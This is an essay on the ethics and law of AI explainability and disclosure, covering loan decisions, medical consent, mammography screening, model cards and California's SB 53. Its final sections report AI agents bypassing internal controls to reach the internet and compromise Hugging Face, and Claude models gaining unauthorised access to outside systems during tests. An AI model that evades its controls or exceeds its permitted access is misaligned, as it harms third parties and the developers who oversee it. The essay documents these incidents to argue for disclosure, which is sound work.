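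Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies to critics of explainability on their own terms. They tend to assume that a more accurate system will produce better outcomes, but in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision and may use the system badly. He concludes that it is this final decision that someone must be able to explain, so an organisation may use an opaque system to support its staff, provided that they can justify their decisions without referring to it. In CK's case, an employee would look at her payment history and give reasons based on that, using the score only as a prompt to look more closely. This arrangement is sensible for mortgages, but a phone company is unlikely to pay for it to sell a contract worth €10 a month.

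### Experiments on how people use explanations

Both the CJEU and Vredenburgh assume that explanations help people challenge decisions. In the following experiments, the participants were not applicants themselves but judged loans, job candidates or hotel reviews with the help of an AI. The experiments therefore show more about how a reader might judge an appeal than about how many people could write a good one.

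In *Preference for Explanations*, Chan (2025) had participants act as loan officers who used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. According to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, people avoided explanations that might force them to confront discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. How much they avoided these explanations depended on how the experiment rewarded them. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the difference between the reward conditions nearly disappeared, so participants were not simply avoiding extra reading.

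This supports giving the applicant a claim to the explanation. If loan officers could decide when to ask for one, they would be least likely to ask when it would reveal something discreditable, whereas an applicant has no such motive to avoid asking.

A second experiment by Chan set fairness aside and looked only at accuracy. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and said what they would pay to see an explanation. Chan found that people ask for too few explanations because they don't foresee how useful one will be when combined with what they already know. For example, someone who knows that the borrower spent those two years at university can discount the gap, but only after learning that it was the reason for the label.

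Applicants know far more about their own lives than a loan officer does, so an explanation should be worth more to them. If they underestimate its value in the same way, the fact that only 2 percent of the hypothetical lender's applicants read their letters is poor evidence that the letters are useless to the rest. The same is true of applicants ticking a box to decline an explanation. A consequentialist estimating the benefits of explanations could then no longer treat low demand as a sign of low value.

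An applicant who does object depends on whoever reviews her case. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could change their answers after seeing the verdict of an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. They were right 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for a control group without the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their original answer in 72 percent of cases. A reviewer who has already approved a refusal may be just as reluctant to revise it.

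Reviewers can also defer too much to an AI. In a study by Dell'Acqua, also discussed by Buijsman, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Those whose AI was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75 percent accurate, and they spent less time on the task. So the human intervention required by Article 22 may help applicants least when a company has a good system and its staff have stopped checking it. Such a reviewer has something definite to check if the applicant can point to a particular unpaid bill rather than only say that the refusal seems wrong.

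None of these experiments had a refused applicant lodge an appeal. To test this directly, researchers could plant errors in some applicants' files, refuse them all, and give one group a bare refusal, a second a general account of the rules, and a third an explanation of their own result. They could then count how many planted errors each group got corrected. A fourth group, given a bare refusal and a free adviser, would show how much of the benefit comes from the explanation and how much from having someone like Kyle Behm's father.

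## Medical AI: telling the patient and explaining the diagnosis

A man with prostate cancer must choose between surgery to remove his prostate and monitoring the tumour. His doctor recommends surgery and warns him that it can cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction. She doesn't tell him that she used an AI system to reach this recommendation, or that the system analysed his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his medical record. Cohen (2020) uses this case in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether the man has given informed consent, and whether it would make a difference if the doctor had overruled the system and not told him.

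Unlike CK, who knew that a company had scored her and wanted to know how, this patient doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Whether his doctor must tell him that she used AI is a separate question from whether anyone must be able to explain the AI's result. She could tell him she used a system that nobody understands, or give him good reasons for surgery without mentioning the system.

### The case against a duty to tell

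Most ethicists who have written on the subject think doctors must tell patients when they use AI. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) argues that a doctor who doesn't tell them does nothing wrong, though he doesn't deny that telling them may be a good idea. He considers only systems that advise doctors, not surgical robots, and only those that stop learning before doctors use them.

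The rights-based argument he examines starts from a right to refuse AI, which the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed in 2020. Patients can't refuse something they don't know about, so if they have this right, doctors must tell them about the AI. The right must cover any use of AI, because a right to refuse diagnosis by a machine alone would not apply when AI only advises a doctor. Ploug and Holm base this right on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, meaning concerns that fit the scientific evidence and that a group of informed people would find reasonable. A patient might worry, for example, that a few companies will come to monopolise diagnosis.

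Hatherley replies that this further right is far too broad. People have for decades had rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment, but it doesn't follow that patients have a right to refuse it. The right would also become impractical as manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray, MRI and ECG machines, because hospitals would have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who objected.

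These are good objections to a right to refuse, but they are weaker against a right to know. Suppose a hospital's only MRI scanner uses machine learning. A patient can't insist that the hospital buy another, but if he knows about the software he can decline the scan, try another hospital or ask for a second opinion, none of which requires a special right over the hospital's equipment. The objections do show that a claim to be told needs a different basis from Ploug and Holm's.

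Another argument for disclosure is that medical AI carries risks. It can perform badly in a new hospital or on some ethnic groups, and attackers could fool it with altered images. Hatherley thinks the danger of such attacks is exaggerated, since people are more likely to use altered images for insurance fraud. He adds that nobody expects doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which has shut down operating theatres. He thinks hospitals should fix unreliable or biased systems, limit their role or stop using them. He also sees a double standard in making doctors disclose a system's biases when they don't have to disclose their own. A warning shifts responsibility to the patient, and he fears that hospitals would use it to escape blame.

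Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, share this fear. They argue that consent cannot justify using a tool that lacks evidence of safety and effectiveness, and that patients cannot assess such a tool. This shows that a warning isn't enough, but it doesn't show that patients can do without one. A landlord who ought to repair a broken stair should also warn his tenants about it until he does. Cohen, whom they quote, thinks the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor has no good reason to believe the AI's recommendation.

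### What the patient needs to know to consent

The best reply to Hatherley comes from the ordinary law of informed consent. Under the standard that Spector-Bagdady and London quote from case law, doctors must disclose information that a reasonable person in the patient's position would regard as significant in deciding on treatment. Lawyers call such information "material". Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that the use of AI is material because many patients would change their decision if they knew about it.

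Hatherley replies that patients' preferences cannot settle what doctors must disclose, because in a homophobic society many patients would want to know whether their doctor was gay. He also argues that a general aversion to algorithms is irrational when the algorithms do better than people, so a reasonable patient would not have it. Following Cohen, he adds that a doctor doesn't have to list the half-remembered lectures, journal articles and last 30 patients that inform her advice, so it's unclear why she should have to list the AI.

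A defender of disclosure can accept the first answer and base the case on whether the AI's part in the recommendation bears on the patient's choice, rather than on how many patients would object. The man with prostate cancer is weighing a longer life against side effects that may last for years. IBM's Watson for Oncology, one of Hatherley's own examples, ranked treatments by how long patients were likely to survive rather than by their quality of life. If his doctor's system does the same, he has a strong reason to want to know, since he might accept a slightly higher risk of dying to stay continent.

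Hatherley also considers this problem, and replies that textbooks contain value judgments too, and that a doctor who knows the assumptions built into the system can discuss the options with her patient and reach a shared decision. That's right, but if she does this properly, she'll tell him that the recommendation is based on the assumption that he wants to live as long as possible. He will then have the information that mattered most, whether or not she mentions AI. If she doesn't know those assumptions, she can't protect him this way.

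Cohen's comparison with lectures and journals is also weaker when the system changes the doctor's mind. If she planned to recommend monitoring but switched to surgery because the system recommended it, the system acted more like a colleague giving a second opinion. Most patients would expect to be told about the disagreement, whether she followed the system or overruled it.

So the duty is narrower than the one Hatherley attacks. It applies when AI changes the recommendation, builds in a debatable value judgment or lacks good evidence, but probably not when it sharpens an MRI image. Recent medical reviews set similar limits. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* would exempt software that corrects the grammar of a letter the surgeon has approved, but not a system that estimates a patient's own risks or ranks the options. *Patient Refusal of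 LLM-Assisted Care* finds that patients have a weaker claim over the tools a doctor uses to think than over their own bodies. It gives more weight to specific objections, such as objections to the hospital sending records to an outside company or using a model that nobody has validated on people like the patient.

In *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems*, Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet (2025) propose that telling patients about AI should notify them about their care, educate them and promote trust, and meet the standards of informed consent. Notification and consent fit a right the patient holds, while the aim of promoting trust relies on a prediction that disclosure will increase trust, which could be wrong.

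### What happens when people find out

Experiments suggest that people often trust a machine less when they are told they are dealing with one. The best-known early results come from a 2019 study outside medicine, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues. Participants played a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Bots were better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bot was human.

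Luo, Tong and colleagues, in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A chatbot that didn't disclose that it was a chatbot made as many sales as proficient staff and four times as many as inexperienced staff. Purchases fell by about 80 percent when it disclosed this at the start of the call.

The losses in the game count more heavily against disclosure than those in the sales calls. Both players lost when cooperation broke down, which gives a consequentialist a reason to keep the bot's identity secret. In the sales calls, the company lost revenue, but some of the customers who hung up may have been better off without the product.

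*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 more recent experiments, in which people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI in their work. Another of Hatherley's objections to Findley was that nobody had shown that aversion to algorithms extends to the people who use them. These experiments show that it does, although they did not test doctors advising on surgery.

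Patients may react more mildly. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) asked patients to rate replies to medical questions. The patients slightly preferred replies drafted by AI, but were slightly less satisfied when they learned whether a person or AI had written them. A hospital that didn't tell its patients would therefore keep them slightly more satisfied, as long as they didn't find out.

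Patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* differed on whether they wanted to know that their doctor had used AI. One man says he wouldn't ask a plumber what tools he uses, and sees no benefit in knowing about his doctor's. Another would rather know, because he would then understand that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A doctor can't tell what a patient prefers without asking, and it's hard to ask without revealing that AI was used.

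### What Article 50 requires

A European company could no longer legally make sales calls like the ones Luo studied. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The main exception is when it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with AI. Article 50 also sets rules for deepfakes and requires organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions to tell those people they are doing so.

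A patient who describes his symptoms to a hospital chatbot therefore has to know that it is a chatbot. This rule doesn't help Cohen's patient, who talks only to his doctor. An Italian law of 2025 goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. The review itself favours disclosure in proportion to materiality, without a separate signed form for every background algorithm.

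Article 50 makes no exception for conversations that would go better if the patient didn't know they were talking to an AI. This fits the view that people have a right not to be deceived about whom they are talking to. But the rule could equally be justified by its overall results, since people who could never be sure they were talking to a person might stop trusting calls from real nurses. The Italian rule is harder to defend by its results. If nearly every scanner contains some machine learning, nearly every consent form will mention AI, and Spector-Bagdady and London point out that patients already rarely read or understand these forms.

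### Accuracy without an explanation

Suppose the doctor does tell her patient about the system. He asks why it recommends surgery, and she doesn't know. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, expect this to become common. They argue that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation to align their verdicts with it, even though they often won't be able to understand how it works.

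Supporters of accurate black boxes point out that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. They prescribed both because they had evidence that the drugs helped. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, and they gave it up only after clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, patients should ask for proof that a system works on people like them, and a hospital that picks a less accurate system because staff can follow its reasoning will miss diseases that the more accurate one would have found.

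Both sides can cite a system for predicting deaths from pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the ratings to decide who could go home, some of those patients might have died. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model because they could see how it treated asthma and correct it.

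Defenders of accuracy reply that the network made no mistake, because it was predicting deaths under existing care. They say a hospital should use it only for that, or else test it separately for deciding who needs a bed. This seems right, but someone has to realise that the two tasks are different before patients get hurt, and that is much easier after seeing asthma listed as a factor that lowers the risk of death.

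### Justifying a result instead of explaining it

A doctor may be able to give her patient good reasons for following an AI system's recommendation without knowing how the system reached it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish the reasons that moved someone to make a decision from the reasons that make it a good one. Common explanation tools are meant to provide the first kind, but they rely on simpler models that match the original system only around a single case, so the factors they list for one patient may be wrong for the next.

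Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They add that an explanation may give people no reason to trust a model. Their example is a simple, open rule for allocating donated organs that is otherwise fair but penalises patients who drive a red sports car. People who understood this rule would trust it less.

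The distinction between explaining a recommendation and justifying it is useful in clinical care. Suppose the system recommends monitoring a patient's tumour instead of treating it, and an explanation shows that it gave weight to his postcode. This doesn't help him decide whether to wait. A justification might be that the tumour is small and slow-growing, and that he dreads incontinence more than a slightly higher risk of the cancer spreading. He can check the facts and say whether the doctor has understood what he dreads.

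Anantharaman Muralidharan and colleagues have imagined a second AI, based on a language model, that writes justifications for a medical AI's recommendations. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, are sympathetic to the idea in principle but wary of it in practice. They compare such an AI to a brilliant speechwriter whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Since the speechwriter could make a convincing case for nearly anything, the patient learns very little from hearing one. They also wonder why the hospital wouldn't use the second AI to make the recommendations if it could reliably spot the first one's mistakes.

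One reply is that a doctor can check an argument without knowing where it came from. An argument for the wrong treatment must have a flaw, perhaps because it cites a test result that isn't in the file or leaves out one that is. To measure how often doctors catch such flaws, a hospital could give them justifications for recommendations it knows to be wrong, mixed in with sound ones, and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

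The kind of reason a patient is owed depends partly on what he needs to know. CK needed to know what the company had actually done with her data, because its account didn't match the result. A patient mostly wants to know whether an operation is right for him, and a sound justification answers that question. But if he suspects that the system recommends cheaper treatment to people of his ethnicity, he needs to know, as CK did, how it actually reached its result, and a good argument for the cheaper treatment won't tell him that.

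### What doctors gain from transparent systems

Most arguments for explainable medical AI concern what doctors owe patients. Lim and colleagues instead ask what doctors gain from it. In one of their examples, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that the patient's ethnic group has a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked. She changes her plan and will remember the disease when treating future patients.

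If a black-box system disagreed with a doctor's plan, she would face a dilemma. If the system is usually more accurate than she is, sticking to her plan is probably worse for the patient. If she defers, she abandons her judgment without knowing what was wrong with it, and can hardly account for her decision to anyone. Transparent systems can also lead to discoveries. Lim and colleagues describe an AI that predicted outcomes after cardiac arrest and linked them to creatinine, a substance doctors measure in the blood. This link led researchers to develop a new score for choosing patients for a particular form of life support.

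This argument depends on better results for patients, but people who aren't consequentialists can accept it too. As Lim and colleagues point out, well-being matters on most plausible ethical theories. Transparency gives hospitals a reason to prefer a system, but they must weigh that reason against any loss of accuracy or speed. The reason is weaker in an emergency, because a doctor who stops to study an explanation may delay urgent treatment.

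A transparent system can be better for patients than a more accurate opaque one if doctors use its reasons to correct enough of its mistakes. In an invented example, an opaque system gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, and doctors always follow it. A transparent one gives the right answer in 880. By reading its reasons, doctors correct 40 of its 120 mistakes but wrongly overrule 10 of its right answers. They end up with 880 + 40 − 10 = 910 right answers, so the transparent system is better for patients. If they correct only 20 mistakes, they end up with 890, and the hospital should buy the opaque one.

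So far, it isn't clear that doctors can correct enough mistakes. Lim and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations didn't improve results, apparently because clinicians didn't understand what the explanations implied. They conclude that hospitals need better-designed explanations and better training. They also think that even odd explanations could be useful. If a system recommends palliative care partly because a patient plays badminton, his doctor might guess that badminton stands for an active life and ask him what he values. But a resourceful doctor can find a plausible interpretation of almost any factor, which is the fault Lim and colleagues found with the speechwriter.

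### The mammography trial

A Swedish trial gives an idea of what screening programmes could lose under a strict duty to explain. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. Screening with AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

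The table gives the main results from Gommers and colleagues, with detection rates per 1,000 women from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Result | With AI | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
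| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If a law banned any medical system whose results nobody can fully explain, and this system fell under the ban, screening would catch 67 fewer of every 1,000 cancers (738 instead of 805), going by the percentages in the first row. False alarms would not fall to make up for this.

That doesn't mean 67 more deaths. Among 100,000 women, the AI method detected about 140 more cancers at screening, but only about 21 fewer women had a cancer diagnosed later, after a clear result. Gommers and colleagues found that this second difference could easily be due to chance. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been larger by then, but others might never have caused any trouble, and the women who had them would have been treated unnecessarily. The law would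 still be a bad one on these figures, but the number of deaths it would cause is uncertain.

It's also doubtful that a sensible duty to explain would rule the system out. Radiologists still read every mammogram, so if they call a woman back, they can show her the shadow that worried them. But they can't explain the risk score. This matters most to a woman whose mammogram got a low score and so was read by only one radiologist, who missed her tumour. She could reasonably ask why a second one never looked. The hospital could justify this by saying that women with such scores rarely have cancer and that the method finds more cancers overall, but it couldn't tell her what in her own mammogram produced the low score.

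A woman whose cancer emerges after AI gives her a clear result that no one can explain has a serious complaint, but banning unexplainable AI would not prevent such cases. Lund University reports 93 cancers that emerged after a clear result under the standard method and 82 with AI. Even if we compare complaints one person at a time, as Scanlon does, we must weigh her lack of an explanation against the complaint of a woman whose tumour grew for another two years because her hospital could not use the AI. In this case, contractualists and consequentialists should both accept AI whose results cannot be explained.

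People who favor transparency on rights-based grounds and those who favor it on consequentialist grounds may still disagree about telling women that AI is used in their screening. Lund University says that a woman being screened notices no difference, and since she never interacts with the AI, Article 50 doesn't require anyone to mention it. Adding a line to the invitation would have almost no downside unless it put women off coming. Pearce, Carter and colleagues warn in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that lower attendance could offset the benefits of AI, particularly in Australia, where attendance is already relatively low.

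The Swedish figures suggest that attendance would have to fall by more than a fifth to cancel the gain from AI, assuming that the women who stayed away had the same risk as the rest. Standard screening finds 500 cancers among 100,000 women, and screening with AI finds as many among about 78,000. If 2 percent of 100,000 women stayed away, screening with AI would miss about 13 cancers. A consequentialist would want to know what good the notice does before accepting even that loss. Someone who thinks women are owed the notice would send it anyway, and try to word it so that they keep coming.

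### Whether patients could waive an explanation

If doctors did owe patients an explanation of every AI result, patients who prefer accuracy could presumably waive that duty, as people can waive most claims they have on others. Something like this happened in the Swedish trial. According to its registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, women could opt out, and those who didn't never learned which method the radiologists had used for them. But not opting out is weak evidence of a waiver, because some of these women may not have read the letter.

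Women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* found it acceptable to introduce AI without explicit consent, provided that health professionals judge it at least as good as existing screening. A consequentialist can treat this as good evidence that most women wouldn't mind, but the women interviewed can't waive a duty that a hospital owes to other women.

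For a waiver to be real, the woman would need a choice. The invitation could say that the clinic uses a system nobody can fully explain, that the system finds more cancers, and that any woman can have two radiologists read her images instead. Without that option, she would have to accept the AI or go without screening. Spector-Bagdady and London criticise this arrangement as coercive when clinics present it as consent.

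Letting women refuse the AI has a fairly small effect on radiologists' workload and the number of cancers found if few women do so. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 women refuse. Radiologists would do 10,000 readings of their mammograms instead of about 5,600, and screening would find about seven fewer cancers among them. Banning the AI for everyone would mean about 88,000 extra readings and 140 fewer cancers found. So even a hospital that took the duty to explain very seriously could use the AI for everyone who agreed to it. The harder case is a country with too few radiologists to offer the choice, where respecting one woman's refusal could mean that another waits months for her mammogram.

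A patient who doesn't care how the system works can waive her own explanation, but she can't waive anything on other people's behalf. Later patients may still benefit if her doctor learns something from a transparent system, and the hospital still has a duty to check that the system works at all. She can also agree to AI before a screening without giving up all questions afterwards. If a tumour appears a year later, she may want to know what score the system gave her mammogram and how many people looked at it. The hospital can tell her both even if it can't explain the score.

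## Model cards and safety reports under California's SB 53

A hospital choosing a screening system needs to know whether it works on patients like its own. In 2018, developers rarely told buyers this, even when they documented their models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a one- or two-page document stating the model's intended uses, test results and limits.

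CK wanted an explanation of one decision about herself. A model card describes a model in general and is the same for everyone, so it is harder to say whom a developer would wrong by not writing one.

### What a model card is for

The template has nine sections, and most of them require only short factual entries, such as the model's version or the source of the test data. The most demanding section requires developers to report results separately for different groups, for example by age, sex and skin type, because an average can hide a failure in one group. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Nobody had noticed these failures until the systems were in use and the people affected complained.

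Developers should also report results for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain why with a failed discrimination suit against General Motors in 1976. The company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, but the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. The judges considered women and Black people separately, and concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women.

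The proposal lists seven kinds of reader, and six of them would use a card to make better choices. A software company can pick a model that suits its product, and a policymaker can learn how a system might fail. These are consequentialist reasons for publishing cards, and they would lapse if nobody used the cards. The list ends with the people a model affects, who could use a card to "pursue remedies". People seek remedies when someone has wronged them, so this comes closer to a rights-based reason.

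The people a system is used on need different facts from its buyers. Police who use face recognition want a system that rarely misses a suspect, while a passer-by wants one that rarely flags an innocent person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that a model card report both kinds of error and explain which of them the developer gave priority. But they don't claim that developers owe anybody a card, and they let companies keep training techniques and data private. If passers-by had a claim to the error rates, a developer would need a good reason to withhold them, but under this proposal it can withhold them without giving one.

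*Transparency for AI systems* criticises model cards for concentrating on outcomes, when people also care about how an institution reaches its decisions. It proposes that developers disclose which values they considered when designing a system and how well the finished system realises them. In the passer-by's case, the developers might disclose that they accepted more false alarms to miss fewer suspects.

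Some evidence suggests that people choosing a model pay attention to its card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. The finding doesn't show whether those people ended up with more suitable models, and it doesn't cover the passer-by, who can be affected by a model without downloading it. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they wanted outside audits as well.

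### From cards to risk reports

A two-page model card can cover a smile detector, which has a single use. A chatbot that writes code, gives medical advice and plans holidays has too many intended uses to list briefly, so developers began to write system cards, which are longer reports on a released model that include its safety tests. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 ran to dozens of pages. Much of it covered what a malicious person could do with the model, which had hardly come up in the original proposal for model cards.

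Risk reports go further than system cards, which mostly give test results. They use such results to support a conclusion about how dangerous a company's models are. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), the AI company Anthropic concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

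By August 2026 Anthropic's risk report had grown to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. It covered misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also disclosed an internal model it has no plans to release. Model cards are mainly meant to help customers decide whether a model suits them, and that purpose doesn't apply to a model without customers. If outsiders have a reason to know about this one, it is that the model might be dangerous to them.

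### How much companies disclose

Most companies publish far less than this. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one a company satisfies, such as disclosing a model's size, where its training data came from or how people use it. They ask each company to submit a report, and if it doesn't, they look for the information themselves.

The latest scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) are from December 2025 and cover 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, although anyone can download their models' weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.

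Part of the fall may come from changes in the scoring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that 2025 was the first year the researchers changed the indicators, and that they made several stricter. But under the same new indicators, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 while two companies raised theirs significantly. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent the year before to 30 percent.

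The index is a good measure of how much companies disclose, but a consequentialist would give more points for a disclosure that prevents harm than for one that satisfies curiosity. Someone who thinks disclosure is owed would first ask who has a claim to each item. A company could raise its score by ten points without telling the passer-by anything about false alarms.

### What SB 53 requires

Disclosure in the United States was still largely voluntary when the researchers compiled these scores. That changed on January 1, 2026, when the California Legislature's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53*, 2025) took effect. The law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

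The table shows what a large developer must disclose. The law firm Fisher Phillips also lists the incident deadlines and the date of the first annual summary in its guide to the bill, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

| Information | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | Public | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change |
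| Transparency report on a new frontier model | Public | By the day of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident that puts lives in imminent danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
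| Anonymised summary of incidents, from the state | Public | Yearly, starting by January 2027 |

A transparency report states the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card, so the law requires some companies to do what they were already doing.

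SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A face recognition system that keeps flagging innocent people does not meet this definition, however large its developer.

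Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The summaries about internal use go to the state confidentially. SB 53 also exempts incident reports, employee reports and these summaries from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't get them by filing a request. The public can report incidents too, through a system that SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up.

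### Evidence for later laws

Officials gave almost entirely consequentialist reasons for SB 53. The California Legislature found that reporting lets the government monitor, assess and respond to dangerous new capabilities. The governor's press release, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), praised a law that "builds public trust", which is also a predicted effect.

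*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the fullest account of the law's rationale. It describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

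If the aim is to provide evidence for policy, the evidence should go to policymakers. That aim supports the confidential reports but doesn't obviously require publishing anything. The best consequentialist argument for publishing is that nobody knows in advance which policymakers will need the evidence. Singer and colleagues report that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, and they hope California's experience will inform federal policy. A public document is available to all of these governments, and to researchers who might notice an error.

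The rationale could also stop applying. Suppose that by 2030 legislators know which precautions work and have made them compulsory. Further reports would then add little evidence, and a consequentialist would abolish them if their burdens outweighed their benefits. Anyone with a claim to know about the dangers they are exposed to would still have that claim.

### What US law leaves undisclosed

In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad legal requirement for AI companies in the United States outside California to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm.

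Other laws apply only when an incident has particular consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after breaches that expose certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. If a company discovers alarming behaviour in testing and none of these conditions holds, it may have no clear duty to tell the public. Members of Congress have proposed a law requiring reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

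Recent incidents show how wide the gap is. In July 2026 OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic published an account of three cases in July, found a fourth in August, and notified everyone affected.

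Even SB 53 would probably not have required a report of a break-in like these, because a model that enters someone's computers by mistake and hurts nobody seems to fall outside its definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury resulting from the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When an incident does qualify, the law requires the developer to report it to the state, but not to the owner of the computers.

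### The right to know and the duty to warn

The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into seem to have had a claim to be told, whatever the law required. In *The Right to Know* (2021), the philosopher Lani Watson defends epistemic rights, or rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. Familiar examples are a patient's right to her test results and people's right to know how companies use their personal data. In both cases, the information is about the person who has the right. A safety report is about a model, so a defender of the public's right to read it needs some other connection between the public and the report. The most promising is that the model puts people at risk.

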